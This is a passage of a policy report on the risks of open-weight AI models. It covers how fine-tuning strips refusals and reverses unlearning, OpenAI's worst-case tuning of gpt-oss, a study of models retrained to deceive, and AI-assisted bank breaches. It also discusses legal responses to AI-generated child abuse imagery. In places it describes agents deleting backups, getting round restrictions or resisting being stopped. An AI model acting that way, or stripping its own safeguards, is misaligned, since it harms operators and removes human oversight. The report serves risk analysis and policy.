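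Unlearning did no better. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested stopped a model from relearning the removed biology. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which proposes a new method, nearly all of the lost performance returned within 200 steps of further training, whichever method the researchers had used. With the older methods, training on unrelated encyclopedia text was enough to bring it back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities. Since the knowledge can return without being taught again, it was never really gone, and the survey cites the conclusion that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly hides it.

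These defences can still stop a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues briefly trained models on data with only 2% harmful examples, a carefully tuned method called Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could protect a company whose training data accidentally contains a few bad examples, but a criminal has no reason to limit the share of harmful examples to 2%.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

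A developer who can't make the weights tamper-proof can still test how dangerous the model would be after tampering. AISI counts such tests, along with careful selection of training data, among the most important techniques for open-weight models. In 2025 OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The team assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using expert data and a web browser, and another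 at hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level. A model at that level could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, they also compared the results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

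The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, often by a small margin, but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

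The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The version trained for hacking scored below o3 on competition challenges, and none of the models, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Most of the model's failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools, or giving up too early on ideas that were working, and had little to do with security.

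OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision.

OpenAI did not fine-tune rival open-weight models the way it fine-tuned gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. If anything, this exaggerates how much danger gpt-oss added. A bigger problem is that OpenAI may not have found the worst case for gpt-oss, because its training sets were small and its tools basic. The evaluation was also not independent, since OpenAI was testing its own model.

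Comparing each release with the models already available can also let total risk keep growing, because each release looks acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Few developers have reported even this comparison. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

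OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet the study also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the data. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a subject from half the usual material. But it suggests that a developer's statement that it "filtered" the data means little without details of what it removed.

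### Whether filtering can work for hacking

Dangerous biology is probably one of the easier subjects to filter out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering suits precise scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents. Hacking depends less on rare facts. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, understand how the program uses memory, and keep testing ideas until one works. It can learn most of this from ordinary programming material. Much of the writing about security is meant for defenders but can also help attackers. For example, a published patch shows what was wrong with the old version.

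Experts disagree about how much filtering could help. The Singapore Consensus calls work on training data an effective way to limit knowledge of both cyber and biological attacks, although the best evidence comes from biology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive skills. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review for governments, notes that strong coding ability is both commercially valuable and useful for attacks. Few people would want a model trained on so little programming that it was bad at hacking.

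A developer could remove only the most specialised material from its training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes training data that excludes exploit collections, malware source code, and accounts of how attackers operate. The report calls the model's ability on 50 hacking challenges supplied by Irregular "competent but clearly bounded". This result can't show how much the filtering achieved, but the model evidently still learned a fair amount of hacking without that material.

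The failures of gpt-oss support the same conclusion. If a model fails at hacking mainly because it gives up too early or misuses its tools, it will get better as developers fix those general weaknesses, even if they leave security documents out of its training data.

A developer might achieve more by leaving some kinds of practice out of a model's training. Z.ai, for example, could have trained GLM-5.3 without practice at finding flaws. An attacker could try to add that practice later, but this may be harder than getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, since OpenAI's training of gpt-oss on 264 challenges did little to improve it. Defenders would also get a weaker model.

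Rathi and Radford suggest a compromise for closed models: give the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. They found that a developer could train the removed material back in without starting from scratch. A company could adapt this by publishing only the filtered weights and hosting the stronger version itself. Filtering would then only need to make the public version noticeably worse at hacking.

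### Hostile users and ordinary users

These experiments cover the case where someone wants to turn the model into a weapon. Most people who download a model have no such plan and run it with little or no modification, so the behaviour the developer trained into it stays in place. That behaviour includes its refusals, its honesty and its willingness to stop and ask before doing something drastic.

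Safeguards built into the weights matter most for agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by running commands on a computer. Suppose a small company gives a self-hosted agent the passwords to its servers and leaves it to tidy them overnight. The agent might delete the backups to free up space, or get around a restriction that slows it down. No provider is watching, and perhaps nobody at the company is either. The company's main protection is the model's alignment training, which aims to make the model do what its developer and users intend.

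Filtering can't take the place of this training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for knowledge but not for tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse. Earlier experiments removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. An agent's tendency to cut corners may also not come from any particular set of documents that a filter could remove.

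Unlearning may be more useful when a company runs the model on its own servers than it is against criminals. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested how quickly retraining made two models deceive users again. The more fragile model did so in about 4% of tests after ten retraining examples and about 85% after 25. Anyone who wants a deceptive model can easily find 25 examples, but the company has no reason to look for them.

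Ordinary users can still damage a safeguard by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to help with harmful requests. They measured answers to questions, so it is less clear whether fine-tuning makes agents less cautious too. Even so, a company that fine-tunes a model for its own work should probably test it again afterwards. According to Casper and colleagues, the makers of thousands of published text models have disabled the safeguards deliberately. Someone who downloads one of these models to avoid annoying refusals may also get a less careful agent.

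The worst case is loss of control, in which an agent pursues aims that nobody gave it and resists attempts to stop it. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, argues that most research on preventing this assumes an operator who takes at least basic precautions, but someone running a downloaded model may take none.

The essay reports that when researchers were asked in 2024 why this did not worry them more, they usually answered that closed models were ahead. They expected laboratories to see the danger first, which would give the world time to stop the release of equally capable open-weight models. The essay objects that a laboratory might keep quiet about the danger, that researchers don't agree on what would count as a serious warning, and that other developers might release their models anyway. It also argues that a country acting alone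 could not solve the problem, because an uncontrolled agent could do harm far from where it started.

Events in 2026 gave each side some support. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so the warning came from a closed laboratory, and the public heard about it. Z.ai nevertheless published GLM-5.3 the following month. According to the essay, a lag of about a year is too short for governments to negotiate global rules. The lag in hacking ability is now shorter than that.

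An open-weight agent built on a model as large as GLM-5.3 could not easily copy itself to other machines unnoticed. Smaller models are easier to move but less capable. The server's owner can also switch the agent off, but only if they notice something is wrong.

Even when no provider is monitoring its agents, a company can log what they do, limit which passwords they can use, and require a person to approve risky commands. Developers could make these protections more common by switching them on by default in the agent software they publish. A criminal would turn them off, but a company with untidy servers would probably leave them on.

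## Finding self-hosted models through scans, investigations and rented servers

Outsiders can sometimes find a machine running a self-hosted model if its owner has left it open to the internet or used it in an attack, even though they can't read the logs that companies or criminals keep of their own AI agents. The largest models also need so much memory that many users have to rent servers from a company, which may know who they are.

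### Scanning the internet for Ollama

Ollama is a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting makes it accept requests from anyone on the internet, and many people have changed it, on purpose or by mistake.

*Silent Brothers* describes how SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for these machines with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. Over 293 days they found 175,108 machines in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

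Far fewer than 175,000 machines were running at any one time. The scan detected 36% of the machines only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of its 7.23 million detections. Home internet addresses also change, so the total may include some machines more than once.

Just over 48% of the machines reported that their models could use tools, meaning they could call other software, for example to run code or search files. At least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, gave their models standard instructions to ignore safeguards. This may be an undercount, because the researchers could see instructions only where a machine revealed them. A model that has already lost its refusals through fine-tuning also doesn't need such instructions.

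Most of the models were small. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common families, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, less than a fiftieth as many as GLM-5.3 has. The scan therefore provides little evidence about who runs the models that worry governments most.

The scan also missed every machine that kept Ollama's default setting, so it can't show how many people run models privately. A careful criminal would keep that setting on his own computer but might still use somebody else's exposed machine, because the owner pays for the electricity and, if the machine is in a home, its traffic looks like an ordinary person's. An investigator who traced an attack to that machine could question someone who had only misconfigured a program.

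About 32% of the exposed machines, or 56,000, were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can switch off a customer's server. SentinelLABS points out that security teams often can't do the same to a computer in somebody's home. The researchers couldn't tell what kind of network 16% to 19% of the machines were on, depending on the method.

### Counting modified copies

Hugging Face's public pages show some of the modified models that people share. The site listed three fine-tuned versions of *GLM-5.3* in early September, but there may have been others, because it links a version to the original only if the uploader names the original. The count also doesn't distinguish a version tuned to answer medical questions better from one tuned never to refuse anything.

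People who remove a model's safeguards often say so in its name, which makes these models easier to count. Casper and colleagues put the number of such text models in the thousands. Counting by name misses modified models that have ordinary names or are kept private. A criminal group could make its own, since stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee report.

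Download counts don't help much either. Someone who downloads a model may delete it the same day or run it for years.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker stole customer data from several South Korean financial companies. At least nine banks disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local news reports, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. The chairmen behind the November House report called the attacks an early warning.

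*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes the servers behind the attacks. The hacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

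Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, explains how CrowdStrike identified the models. CrowdStrike linked all the attacks to one internet address, where it found ARTEX running and a folder that anyone could open. A document in the folder told an AI model how to carry out penetration tests and mentioned a second server in Hong Kong. That server had more open folders, which contained ARTEX settings and records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. CrowdStrike concluded that ARTEX had mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and that the hacker had used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in some of the Claude Code sessions.

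The hacker probably did not host the DeepSeek model himself. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought he had likely reached it through a reseller, a service that sells access to AI models. If the reseller passed his requests on to DeepSeek, DeepSeek could have seen them, though perhaps not who sent them. If the reseller ran its own copy, only the reseller could have seen them. It is less clear how he used GLM-5.3. He could have downloaded it, but its size makes it more likely that he used a copy someone else hosted.

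The breaches are therefore weak evidence about models that nobody can monitor, and better evidence that monitoring fails when a company doesn't look or can't tell its customers apart. News reports also said Claude played a large part in the attacks, but Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so a Claude Code session does not prove that Claude produced the responses.

Investigators got most of their clues from the hacker's carelessness. In one session he asked for help with a résumé and gave a location in the Chinese province of Guangdong. Even the location may be false. He first entered a birth date that would make him 19 this year and then gave his age as 26, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. By then, police had found 28 internet addresses connected to the attacks, most of which hid his location.

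After the attacks, ARTEX's developer stopped publishing the tool's source code and its GitHub page came down, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Anyone who already had a copy could keep using it.

### Local models on a North Korean server

The evidence of self-hosting is firmer for Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korean intelligence. The South Korean security company Genians spent months studying servers the group used to control infected computers. Logs contained traces of three programs for running models locally: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Ollama had left the key files it creates on first launch, and GPT4All had left the database it creates when a user connects documents for a model to search. Genians suggests that the group could have used this feature to ask a model about stolen files.

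OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Kimsuky deployed local models to automate attacks. Genians more cautiously judged that the group was still learning and experimenting, and found no sign that it had fine-tuned a model. The server also held software for connecting programs to OpenAI's hosted models, so the group had apparently not settled on local ones.

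CrowdStrike and Genians both learned about the models because the hackers kept their AI files on servers they also used for attacks. A hacker who ran the model on a separate computer and copied only the finished commands to the attack server would leave much less to find. The victim's records would show what the commands did, but usually not whether a person or a model had written them.

### How much memory the largest models need

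Large models run on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic these models use. A common type has 80 gigabytes of memory. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Dividing that by 80 gigabytes and rounding up gives the smallest number of these accelerators that can hold the model.

| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory | 80 GB accelerators |
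|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 8 | 753 GB | 10 |
| GLM-5.3, compressed | 753 billion | 4 | 377 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| A model of a size common in the Ollama scan | 14 billion | 4 | 7 GB | 1 |

These are minimums. GLM-5.3's published files are slightly larger than the table suggests because some of its weights take up two or four bytes each. A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which can be a lot during a long hacking task. Servers often hold eight accelerators, so the uncompressed GLM-5.3 would need two servers of this type. Newer chips have more memory. Six of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200s could hold GLM-5.3, and ten could hold Kimi K3.

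The 14-billion-weight model fits on a gaming computer. Few people own the equipment for the other three, so most users of the strongest open-weight models either pay a company to host the model or rent servers to run it themselves. Someone who rents a server can keep the conversations private, but the company that owns the server still deals with a customer, receives payment and can switch the machine off.

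### What customer checks can achieve

Cloud companies could check who is renting before they provide a large amount of computing power, much as banks do with "know your customer" checks. A cloud company would verify the renter's identity, find out who owns the business, compare the names with lists of people it may not serve, and keep the records in case police ask for them.

US export rules already encourage such checks. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) sets conditions for licences to export certain advanced chips. The buyer must have strict procedures to stop barred people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users that are based, or have a parent company based, in China, Russia, North Korea or five other places. Data centres have good reason to comply because they will probably want to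 buy more chips.

These checks concern who the customer is, so a hacker in an unlisted country could easily pass them. He could also use a stolen identity or a front company, or buy access through a reseller, as the hacker in South Korea apparently did. But each of these workarounds takes effort and may leave evidence. If police later trace an attack to a rented server, they can use the customer's verified name as a lead. They wouldn't have that lead if the hacker had run the model on a home computer that never appeared in the attack.

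### The US rule of November 2026

American chip controls originally covered physical shipments, so a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. BIS (2026) describes its rule of 19 November as a way to stop companies from avoiding the controls in this way.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is now required for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Because the parent company's location also counts, a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

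The rule also requires exporters to get licences before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction.

Like other chip controls, the rule does little about existing models. It doesn't require a licence to download GLM-5.3 or to run it on chips someone already owns. It wouldn't cover a British hacker who rents ten accelerators, because the hacker isn't a Chinese company. It might not cover a small Chinese company that rents ten either, because developers train large models on thousands, so ten might not count as a "significant" amount. The rule also doesn't require data centres to find out which models their customers run.

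### Compression and smaller models

The memory requirement is easier to meet than the table suggests if the user is willing to accept a slow model. GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only part of its weights for each word. As Sokhansanj explains, software can keep the parts in use on a graphics card and the rest in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper. When the model is also compressed, an expensive desktop computer can run even very large models, though slowly.

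Slowness may not protect victims much. In Z.ai's attack-building test, *GLM-5.3* completed 130 tasks with a limit of six hours per task, and still completed 105 with a limit of two hours. Z.ai calculated these times for a service that produces 115 tokens per second. A home computer producing 10 tokens per second would need about 23 hours to do two hours of that work. That is too slow for a business with thousands of customers, but a criminal with one target could leave the computer running overnight and through the next day. Compression might also make the model worse at hacking, where one wrong step can ruin a long attack.

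Small models are improving as well. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top-end gaming card could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real gap could be longer because small models may be tuned to do well on tests. The estimate was for general ability. If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a model running on a gaming computer could match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, by about April 2027. That is far from certain, but checks on people who rent large servers will probably become less useful each year.

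Smuggling is a bigger problem for controls on Chinese developers than for customer checks. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a model, and smuggled chips can end up in data centres that don't check their customers. But a criminal who wants only ten chips can buy them legally in most countries if he has the money.

### The privacy cost of inspection

To find out which model a customer runs, a cloud company would have to look inside the rented machine. It could search the disk for files that match known models, but a modified version wouldn't match, and the customer could encrypt the disk. Reading the machine's memory would reveal more, including the prompts. Some AI chips can now encrypt a customer's work so that even the cloud company can't read it, and a rule requiring inspection might have to ban this feature.

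If cloud companies had to inspect every machine, hospitals and law firms that rent private servers would lose much of the privacy they are paying for, but criminals could move to providers abroad. Cloud companies would also collect a great deal of confidential information that hackers might steal or governments might demand.

Under a narrower system, the company would not inspect what is on the server. It would verify large customers, hand over their records when a court orders it, and disconnect a server when victims show that it is attacking them. It could do this without knowing whether the customer uses AI. The system would still expose some people with good reasons to hide. A dissident who rented a server to plan a protest, for example, would have to give the company her name.

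## Laws on image generators used to make child abuse imagery

Investigators usually find a self-hosted model because its owner used it in an attack or left a server open. They have more experience with cases of people using image generators, models that turn a written description into a picture, to make child abuse images. Police in several countries have arrested people for this since 2023. The best-known image generator that people can run at home is Stable Diffusion, which works on a gaming computer. Stability AI and its partners published its weights in 2022.

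American and British law both punish people over AI-generated child abuse imagery. Britain has also passed a law against possessing a model that has been adapted to produce it, which amounts to a ban on possessing certain model weights.

### How police found Steven Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The user had apparently sent AI-generated abuse images to a child's account and said he had made them with Stable Diffusion. Police linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

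Police found three AI-generated images in Anderegg's Instagram account. Devices in his home held more than 13,000, many of them sexual images of children, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*. He ran the model on his own laptop, so probably nobody would have learned of the larger collection if he hadn't shared any of the images. Meta could also read his messages, which a company can't do when messages are end-to-end encrypted.

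The crime can continue after a company reports it. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2024), says the images were produced between 20 October and 28 December 2023. If those dates are right, Anderegg continued for about two months after Meta's report.

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of children, distributing them, sending them to a child under 16, and possessing them. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three.

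### Private possession under Stanley v. Georgia

The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which police had found obscene films in a man's house. Obscene material is, roughly, sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious value. The First Amendment does not protect it, and a state can ban its sale. But the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for having it at home.

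The First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, even if they are not obscene. The Supreme Court held this in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) because a child is abused to make the images and suffers again as they circulate. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it let states punish private possession as well. It distinguished *Stanley v. Georgia*, in which the state had wanted to protect Stanley's mind from his films, because Ohio was trying to protect children by shrinking the market.

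In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court refused to extend this reasoning to virtual images, in which no real child appears. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law that covers virtual images only if they are obscene. Prosecutors charged Anderegg under that law with producing, distributing and possessing images.

| Image | Having it at home | Distributing it |
|---|---|---|
| Real child | Crime | Crime |
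| No real child, obscene | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit | Crime |
| No real child, not obscene | Protected | Protected |

The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It argued that offenders could use virtual images to groom children, that viewing them could make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real images, and that police increasingly couldn't tell virtual images from real ones. On 25 August 2026 the judges upheld the dismissal. They found that the Supreme Court had considered and rejected all four arguments in 2002. They had misgivings about applying that decision to today's technology, but said only the Supreme Court could change it.

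Two of the government's arguments have become stronger since 2002. Investigators may now spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist, and someone with photographs of a real child can claim that a model made them. The market argument has also changed. In 2002 the Court thought that convincing fakes would drive real images off the market, since few people would risk prison to make real ones. Judge Lee, in a separate opinion that one colleague joined, noted that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a dataset used to train image generators. If people want real images as training material, virtual images could increase the demand for real ones.

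The evidence for the other two arguments is thinner. The Seventh Circuit judges found the research inconclusive on whether viewing such images leads people to abuse children. The government had mostly repeated what it said in 2002. Judge Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case came up. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also argues that the Court needs to clarify the law.

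### The charges that survived

The ruling offers limited protection. Someone who has virtual images at home usually either made them or got them from somebody else. If he made them, prosecutors can charge him with production, as they did Anderegg, and that charge carries 5 to 20 years in prison. If he downloaded them, they can charge him with receiving them. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit held that receiving obscene material over the internet is not the private possession that *Stanley* protects (Stanford CIS, 2009). The Eighth Circuit also rejected a First Amendment challenge by a man convicted over drawn images under the same 2003 law, according to Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*.

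The production charge may still be open to challenge. A person who makes an image with a self-hosted model comes to possess it at the same time and in the same place, so it seems odd to protect the possession but punish the production. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide this question because the government had appealed only on the possession charge. When the court ruled, Anderegg had not yet stood trial on the remaining charges.

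The government also conceded that none of the charged images showed a real child. It could not say this in many other cases, because offenders often use photographs of real children, including known abuse victims, either in the image itself or to train the model. In 2002 the Supreme Court did not decide how the First Amendment treats altered photographs of real children, but observed that they were closer to the images in *Ferber*.

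### The British offence

Britain has no equivalent of *Stanley*. Its law treats an AI image that looks like a photograph as a photograph and separately bans less realistic images, so possessing either at home is a crime even if the child shown does not exist.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child abuse images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition covers model weights and a website that runs the model for customers. The maximum sentence is five years. In March 2026 the Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, introduced drafting changes to keep the offence consistent across the United Kingdom, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

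The accused has to prove any of the following defences:

- He received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This applies only to possession.
- He did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the tool was. This applies to possession and supply.
- He was preventing or investigating crime, or working for an intelligence agency or on online safety for the regulator, Ofcom.

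A website operator that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know what a file was and removes it promptly after finding out. Company directors are personally liable if they consented to the offence. The offence also covers British people and companies acting abroad.

Because the tool must have been "made or adapted" for this purpose, having ordinary Stable Diffusion on a laptop should not be a crime just because someone could misuse it. The law would clearly cover a derivative fine-tuned on abuse images. A model tuned for adult pornography that will also produce abuse images is a harder case. A prosecutor would probably have to prove its purpose from its name, its training images or the maker's messages.

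The offence adds most where police find a tool but no images, or catch someone who supplies models but makes no images. It may not be in force yet. Most of the Act starts on dates the government chooses, and in late August 2026 the official text still marked section 72 as having no start date. However, bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reported in October that adapting or distributing such models was already illegal. The confusion may come from the Act's separate offence of making or supplying tools for fake intimate images, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force*, a law firm's guide, lists provisions on image generators under that heading. No prosecution under section 72 is publicly known.

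British courts have already punished people for the images themselves. In October 2024 a judge in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years for crimes that included encouraging others to rape children, and making and selling child abuse images using software with AI features. Police caught him after he offered to make an image for an undercover officer.

The law can also hinder safety testing, because a tester who checks whether a model will produce abuse images may commit a crime if it does. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to authorise such tests. A developer could then find the problem before publishing the model's weights, but no British law requires developers to run these tests.

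### Detection when images are shared

A law against having a model at home doesn't help police find out who has one. The Act adds one new way to search, which lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect the traveller of carrying abuse images. Otherwise, police depend mostly on what people send to others.

Platforms commonly use hash matching, which calculates a short fingerprint for each uploaded image and compares it with those of known abuse images. Ofcom now requires pornography sites to do this, according to IBTimes UK's *Porn Sites Face Major Crackdown* (2026). Other new rules require certain platforms to report what they detect to the National Crime Agency (Digital Watch, *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*).

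Hash matching relies on a list of known abuse images, so it misses a newly made image but can stop later copies once analysts have seen the image and added it to the list. To catch new images, a platform needs software that recognises abuse or a user who reports it. Anderegg's images were new, so hash matching would probably not have exposed him.

Finding more images does not help much if nobody has time to follow them up. The American clearing house received roughly 36.2 million reports in 2023, according to NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026).

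### Pressure on distributors

The finding that Judge Lee mentioned came from David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. In December 2023 he reported that LAION-5B, a list of links to nearly six billion captioned images, included links to more than 3,000 suspected abuse images. Outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. Developers had used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion. In response, LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed.

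Thiel had also urged sites to stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, nearly two years after publishing it. By then many people had copies of the file, and the cleaned list could improve only future models.

Payment companies got faster results from Civitai, a large American site where people share image models, many of them derived from Stable Diffusion. Civitai already banned sexual images of children, but payment companies objected to its sexual content more broadly. The site tightened its rules in April 2025 to satisfy them, but its card processor still dropped it in May. Civitai then banned models made to imitate real people, saying it needed to do so to win over a new payment company.

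No court had ordered this, and it probably did more to keep such models away from casual users than any law had. But people moved the banned models elsewhere. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Most were models of adult celebrities, but someone with a model that makes child abuse imagery could move it just as easily, including to a site that takes no card payments. Payment companies also have no duty to explain their decisions or hear appeals, and some of the material they objected to was legal.

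### Whether there are fewer images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them taken down, has counted AI-generated ones since 2023. The table draws on IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and its later figures. The 2024 figure for still images is the charity's two-year total minus the other figures.

| Period | Reports containing AI material | Still images | Videos |
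|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | 6,994 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

Still images fell by about a third in 2025, the year Civitai changed its rules, but the total including videos rose by about 15%. IWF analysts think people switched to video after developers published several open-weight video models, so the payment companies should not be credited with the fall in still images. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found about 40% more still images than in the whole of 2025. That figure leaves out videos, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) points out.

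The IWF's counts therefore give no sign that the volume fell, but they can't show how much it rose, because they depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. One discovery can change the total a lot, because reports contained an average of 36 images or videos each in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The figures also exclude anything that stays on a home computer, and Anderegg's 13,000 images alone outnumber all the still images the IWF counted in 2024 and 2025.

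The analysts also have to recognise an image as AI-generated. They look for obvious mistakes or rely on what victims say, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). As models improve, analysts may mistake more AI images for photographs. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that they identified only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images they recorded in 2025 as AI-generated, so even a small error rate would substantially affect the count of AI images.

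Children's own reports avoid some of these problems, but they count sexual images that children believe someone faked, and not all of the fakes were made with AI. A British removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

None of these figures can show what would have happened without the arrests and bans either. Repeating the same search of the same sites every few months, or recording how often police find generated images on the devices they seize, would give better evidence.

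### Other crimes committed with models at home

A law like section 72 is possible because a model adapted to make abuse images has almost no legitimate use. The same is true of some language models. WormGPT, reportedly built on an open-weight model, was sold on criminal forums in 2023 as a tool for fraud and malware. But such a law would not cover a general-purpose model like GLM-5.3, which cybersecurity defenders also use. For hacking tools that have both legitimate and criminal uses, Britain's Computer Misuse Act bases liability on what the person who makes or supplies the tool intends or expects others to do with it.

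The images are also illegal just to have, whereas having a working exploit can be lawful. Police who find an exploit have to prove what it was for, usually from messages, payments or a past attack.

Detection at the point of sharing has a partial equivalent for fraud and hacking. A collector of images can keep everything on his own machine, but a fraudster has to contact his victims and a hacker has to connect to a network. However, a fraudulent email may look like any other, so a platform may find it harder to recognise than an abuse image. The harm can also begin with the first message, before anyone detects it. Meta's report came too late for the child who received Anderegg's images, though it may have protected others. A report made after a hospital's systems have gone down would help its patients even less.

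Pressure on payment companies would be harder to repeat against a capable general-purpose model. Thousands of businesses support such a model, while hardly anyone defends models made for abuse images or sympathizes with a site that loses its card processor over them. Z.ai also doesn't need card payments to give its weights away.

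## Protecting the targets by patching software and screening DNA orders

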